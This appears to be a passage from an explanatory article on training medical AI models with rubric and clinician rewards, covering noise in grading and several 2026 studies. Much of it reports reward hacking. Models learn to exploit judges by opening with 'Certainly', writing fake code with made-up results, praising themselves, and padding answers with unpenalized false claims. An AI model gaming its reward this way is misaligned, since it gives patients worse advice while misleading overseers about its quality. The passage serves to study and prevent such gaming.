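A smaller gap takes more ratings to detect. When the pass rate is near one half, random flips hardly change the variance of the grades, so measuring a difference in quality with the same confidence takes 1 / 0.74², or about 1.8, times as many ratings. At HealthBench's actual pass rate of 77%, the flips also add variance, and the multiple is about 2.7. Both multiples equal 1 / kappa, because a split rate of 22.5% gives a kappa of 0.55 at a pass rate of one half and 0.365 at 77%. A developer can get the extra ratings from second opinions or by having clinicians grade more answers once each, because random errors cancel out over the whole training run.

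The derivation assumes that every answer has a correct grade, and that a clinician's chance of error doesn't depend on the answer, on the other clinicians or on whether the correct grade is a pass or a fail. The last assumption matters more than it may seem. Three different mixtures of error would all produce HealthBench's pass rate of 77% and its split rate of 22.5%:

| Clinicians' errors | Acceptable answers | How much the gap shrinks |
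|---|---|---|
| They fail some good answers but never pass a bad one | 90% | 15% |
| They make both errors equally often | 86% | 26% |
| They pass some bad answers but never fail a good one | 55% | 49% |

The last row is an extreme case, but physicians do overlook errors. In the simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients, they failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts. The reward signal can therefore be much weaker than the simple derivation implies, even when the split rate is modest.

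In general, the factor is 1 minus the share of bad answers that graders pass, minus the share of good answers that they fail. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies noisy rewards in programming tasks, calls this factor J and interprets it as the grader's distance from random guessing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of reward errors, explains that when answers are compared with their group's average, the only effect of random error is the factor J. Dividing by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek does, adds another factor.

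In the earlier example with 4 right answers out of 16, randomly flipping 13% of grades shrinks the average value of a right answer from +1.73 to about +1.20, and of a wrong answer from −0.58 to about −0.40. Training still moves the model in the right direction, but more slowly.

Experiments in mathematics and programming, where researchers can deliberately reverse correct rewards, mostly support this. Gupta and Joshi report that one model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test when trained with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But another model collapsed at 30%. In programming, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Wrongly passing bad answers also did more harm than wrongly failing good ones, even when J was the same. Developers can therefore often tolerate random error, but we can't infer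 from mathematics and code exactly how much harm it does in medicine.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Suppose four of the 16 replies to the parent of the feverish baby say "take the baby in now", four say only that "young babies with a fever can become ill quickly", and eight say to wait. If graders require explicit advice, only the first four pass, and the vague replies get −0.58. If every grader reads the vague replies as advice to go in, eight replies pass. The explicit and vague replies both get +1, so the model learns to write more of each. Training doesn't favor the explicit version, and adding graders who read the replies the same way won't change that.

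Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the correct reward was always known, and deliberately added errors to it. Random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. A rule that rejected correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

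Training went much worse when the grader wrongly accepted a particular kind of answer. When it accepted answers that were nearly right, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50 of training, and progress stalled. Another grader accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a perfect grader. When the grader instead accepted any answer containing "python", the model began writing imitation computer code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

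A low error rate at the start was no protection, because a grader that wrongly accepts a rare kind of answer makes few mistakes until the model starts producing that kind of answer all the time. Tests on a fixed set of answers can't reveal this, and neither can experiments that flip grades at random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which used random flips in programming tasks, says its controlled tests do not model persistent blind spots.

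Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment with medical answers in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on HealthBench conversations, with a model judging the answers. In some runs they added a bonus for an irrelevant habit, such as using certain words, offering blessings or praising the answer itself.

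| Model | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Self-praise left the model worse than before training. It also took much longer to catch on than the other two habits, which the model was exploiting within 100 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that a habit catches on faster if it already appears often in good answers, because training then reinforces both together. A fourth bonus, for a particular format, had no visible effect on HealthBench, perhaps because the model rarely produced the format by chance. A short training run can therefore fail to reveal a flaw in the judge that would make the model worse in a longer run.

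### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

While Wang and colleagues introduced flaws deliberately, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for flaws that were already there. They used DeepSeek's method to train another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 12,519 medical questions, each with its own rubric, with 16 answers per question. They did two runs that differed only in the judge. One used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B.

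A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided the reference grades. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the answers to 300 test questions and found the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check. They then calculated what share of these criteria, weighted by importance, all three models marked as unmet.

With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% at the first check to 65% by the end. At that point, judging by the panel's assessment, nearly two thirds of what the model seemed to have learned did not show up in its answers. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. For larger models trained against the weak judge, it also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

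The weak judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end of training, so they gave no warning. The panel's score levelled off at about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. HealthBench, which played no part in the training, also showed a peak and a decline:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
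| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

By step 450, the model trained against the weak judge had lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports 25%, but its scores give 19%.) It was still better than the untrained model, so exploiting the judge wasted only part of the benefit of training in this case. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the difference between the two versions could be chance.

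A standard agreement test would have shown little of this. On about 3,200 criteria that medical experts had marked, the weak judge had a macro-F1 of 0.763 and the strong one 0.802, a difference of only four points, even though the model exploited the weak judge much more heavily. Before training, the weak judge disagreed with the panel on 17% of criteria. Physicians in HealthBench disagreed with each other more often than that, although the criteria and answers were different.

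The researchers used language models to sort the wrongly credited criteria, 53,447 in all, including those from two similar runs on science questions. Nearly all of the mistakes were of three kinds. The examples here apply them to the feverish baby:

| Judge's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for an assessment in person within two hours, and the reply gives no deadline |
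| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The reply says only that young babies "can become ill quickly" |
| Accepting something on the same topic | 29.4% | The reply describes how doctors assess a fever but doesn't tell the parent to see one |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both. Physicians in *ClinConsensus* also disagreed about implied advice, so they might have disagreed on some of these criteria.

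No clinician graded the trained models' answers, and the panel is only a partial substitute. Its members each agreed with the medical experts about as well as the strong judge did (0.797 to 0.809), so some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's own mistakes. Its members may also make the same mistakes as each other. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading model judges amount to only about two independent votes. If the same correlation held for a panel of three, it would amount to about 1.6 independent votes. But these doubts apply equally to both runs, so they don't explain why the share rose so much under the weak judge, or why the HealthBench score fell.

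Running the panel at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no other judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood should rise while the model is learning to do what the rubric asks. In the weak medical run, it peaked at step 250, as did the panel's score. A developer could have stopped training there, but the sign can only show whether the model is learning the rubric, not whether the rubric is good.

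### What the rubric left out

Even with the strong judge, the model seems to have learned to write worse answers. The researchers had the panel compare answers from before and after training. With the rubric in front of them, the panel's models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

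| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward adding content. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors and other unwanted content. An answer that adds ten more facts can gain several points, and it usually loses none if two of those facts are false. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of incorrect claims rose with it. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations, since they didn't train a model on a rubric with more penalties to see whether the problem went away.

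The comparison without the rubric was not neutral either. Judges were instructed to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is sensible but favours the untrained model's style, so the 78.4% partly reflects the instructions, though the drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss.

The effect was much smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. These questions may have prompted shorter answers. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller fall with HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding errors. But those rubrics can't explain it, because they weren't used in training or in the ratings without a rubric.

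Judges sometimes give credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, and a better judge makes this mistake less often. Padding and false claims go unpenalized because the rubric doesn't mention them. A better judge helps here too, since overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong judge, but neither a judge nor a clinician can take off points for something the rubric leaves out. If physicians had marked every criterion on these rubrics correctly and in perfect agreement, the model would still have had the same incentive to write long answers with errors in them. High agreement on the criteria therefore doesn't prove that the total score is worth training on.

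### Getting rewards with less clinician labour

Two projects try to produce usable rewards without having physicians write a rubric for every question. Both also take points off for bad content.

Yang and colleagues built Health-SCORE from criteria that physicians had already written for HealthBench's health data tasks, such as turning a parent's account into a clinical note. Software grouped criteria that expressed the same idea, and experts refined the groups into 29 general criteria. Two experts then checked 500 of the assignments and agreed on 95% of them (kappa 0.9). The checking took several weeks, whereas 262 physicians had spent 11 months on HealthBench, but Health-SCORE could not have started without the physicians' work.

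General criteria only make sense for some questions. One of the 29 is that the answer should provide "a combination therapy", which would be wrong for many patients. A language model therefore rates how relevant each criterion is to the question and keeps about 11 or 12 of them. Its choices matched the physicians' original criteria 83% of the time. The reward is the average over the selected criteria, with +1 for each desirable one the answer meets, −1 for each undesirable one it meets and 0 otherwise.

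On held-out health data tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.345 after training with Health-SCORE, 0.321 with criteria that a language model wrote for each question, and 0.278 with a single instruction to follow the user's request. When the researchers applied all 29 criteria to every question, the score fell to 0.051. Training with Health-SCORE also shortened the average answer from 683 tokens (word fragments) to 364, so the model was not getting its reward by padding answers. Yang and colleagues warn that it could still be getting reward through stock phrases or other shortcuts.

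*ConRub-Med* describes a way to write criteria without physicians. Three language models from different companies each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model groups them and keeps only those that all three proposed. The judge then marks each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and the reward is the average of these scores, with a deduction for very long answers.

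ConRub-Med's −1 for a wrong point makes guessing risky. Suppose one answer gets two of three points right and the third wrong, while another gets one right and omits the others. They would score 0.67 and 0.33 with ordinary yes-or-no marks, but both score 0.33 with ConRub-Med's.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,166 questions and tested it on the hardest HealthBench conversations:

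| Version | HealthBench-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6.3 |
| Criteria from one language model | 23.6 to 26.0 |
| Criteria that all three models proposed | 32.7 |
| Plus −1 for wrong content | 36.4 |
| Plus comparisons between tied answers | 39.0 |

With yes-or-no marks, the model earned higher rewards in training but did worse on the medical tests overall, as we would expect if it was getting credit for wrong content. The benefit of the last step is less certain, because the comparisons affected only 0.6% of the groups of answers and the researchers trained each version only once.

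Two medical experts checked the criteria for 17 questions without knowing how the researchers had produced them. Both rated 99% of the criteria that all three models had proposed as clinically relevant, compared with 86% to 87% of those from a single model. Their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.36 to 0.57 depending on the quality they judged. They did not assess the trained model's answers, and 17 questions are too few to find rare mistakes. Requiring three models to agree also doesn't remove errors that all three share, such as outdated advice, and it discards useful points that only one model proposes.

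### Are the tests independent of the rewards?

A rising test score is weak evidence of better answers if the test has the same flaws as the reward. For example, in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, tested it on the remaining 1,000, and apparently used the same judge for both. Anything the model learned that got higher grades from that judge would have raised its test score, even if the answers were no better.

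| Study | Source of the reward criteria | Source of the test criteria | Judge in training | Judge in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | HealthBench physicians | HealthBench physicians | Qwen3-32B | Apparently Qwen3-32B |
| Health-SCORE | Condensed from HealthBench physicians' criteria | HealthBench physicians, and a separate Chinese benchmark | A language model | GPT-4.1 |
| ConRub-Med | Three language models | HealthBench physicians | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |

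Yang and colleagues call their test independent because it uses the physicians' original criteria instead of the 29 general ones. But the 29 came from the same physicians, so the test can't show whether those physicians were right. The criteria from the test conversations may also have influenced the reward. Experts checked 500 assignments, or 10% of the total, which implies about 5,000 criteria. The 477 health data conversations average 10.5 criteria each, which also comes to about 5,000. This suggests that the researchers grouped criteria from all the conversations, including those they later used for testing. The effect is probably small, because 29 general rules can't hold much detail about one conversation.

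The Chinese benchmark, CSEDB, is a better check, since other experts wrote its criteria for other tasks. Models trained with Health-SCORE got the best results there too. The researchers also repeated part of their evaluation with a second judge and found nearly the same gains. However, both judges came from OpenAI, and the repeat covered only a model that had the criteria in its prompt.

ConRub-Med's main test, HealthBench-Hard, is more independent of the training reward. Physicians wrote the test criteria, language models wrote the reward criteria, and the judges came from different companies. A search also found no HealthBench-Hard questions in the training data. The gain from 6.3 to 39.0 therefore can't be due to memorized questions or one judge's quirks.

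However, the gain hardly carried over to multiple-choice medical tests. Scores on four of the five tests rose by 0.4 to 3.5 points, and the score on the other fell by 4.6. Training raised a larger model's HealthBench-Hard score from 9.5 to 33.2, but three of its five multiple-choice scores fell. The models may have learned to say more of what they already knew, which would be harmless and wouldn't show up on a multiple-choice test. Or they may have learned to write in a way that rubrics reward.

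HealthBench can't settle which, because it also scores answers with a rubric, with 76% of the weight on things an answer should contain. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose by almost half, while judges without a rubric rated the model's answers to HealthBench questions slightly worse than before. Health-SCORE and ConRub-Med both penalize bad content, so their models may have avoided this problem, but neither project had clinicians compare answers from before and after training.

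Such a test would not need many clinicians. Suppose the untrained model's answer really is better on 78% of questions, as the judges without the rubric rated it in Mahmoud and colleagues' main comparison. Suppose also that any two clinicians agree on 70% of pairs, as in Lyu and colleagues' study, and that their disagreements are random. Each clinician would then err on about 18% of pairs and choose the untrained model's answer on about 68%. With 100 pairs and one clinician per pair, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 points, small enough to show that training had made the answers worse. At five minutes a pair, this would take just over eight hours.
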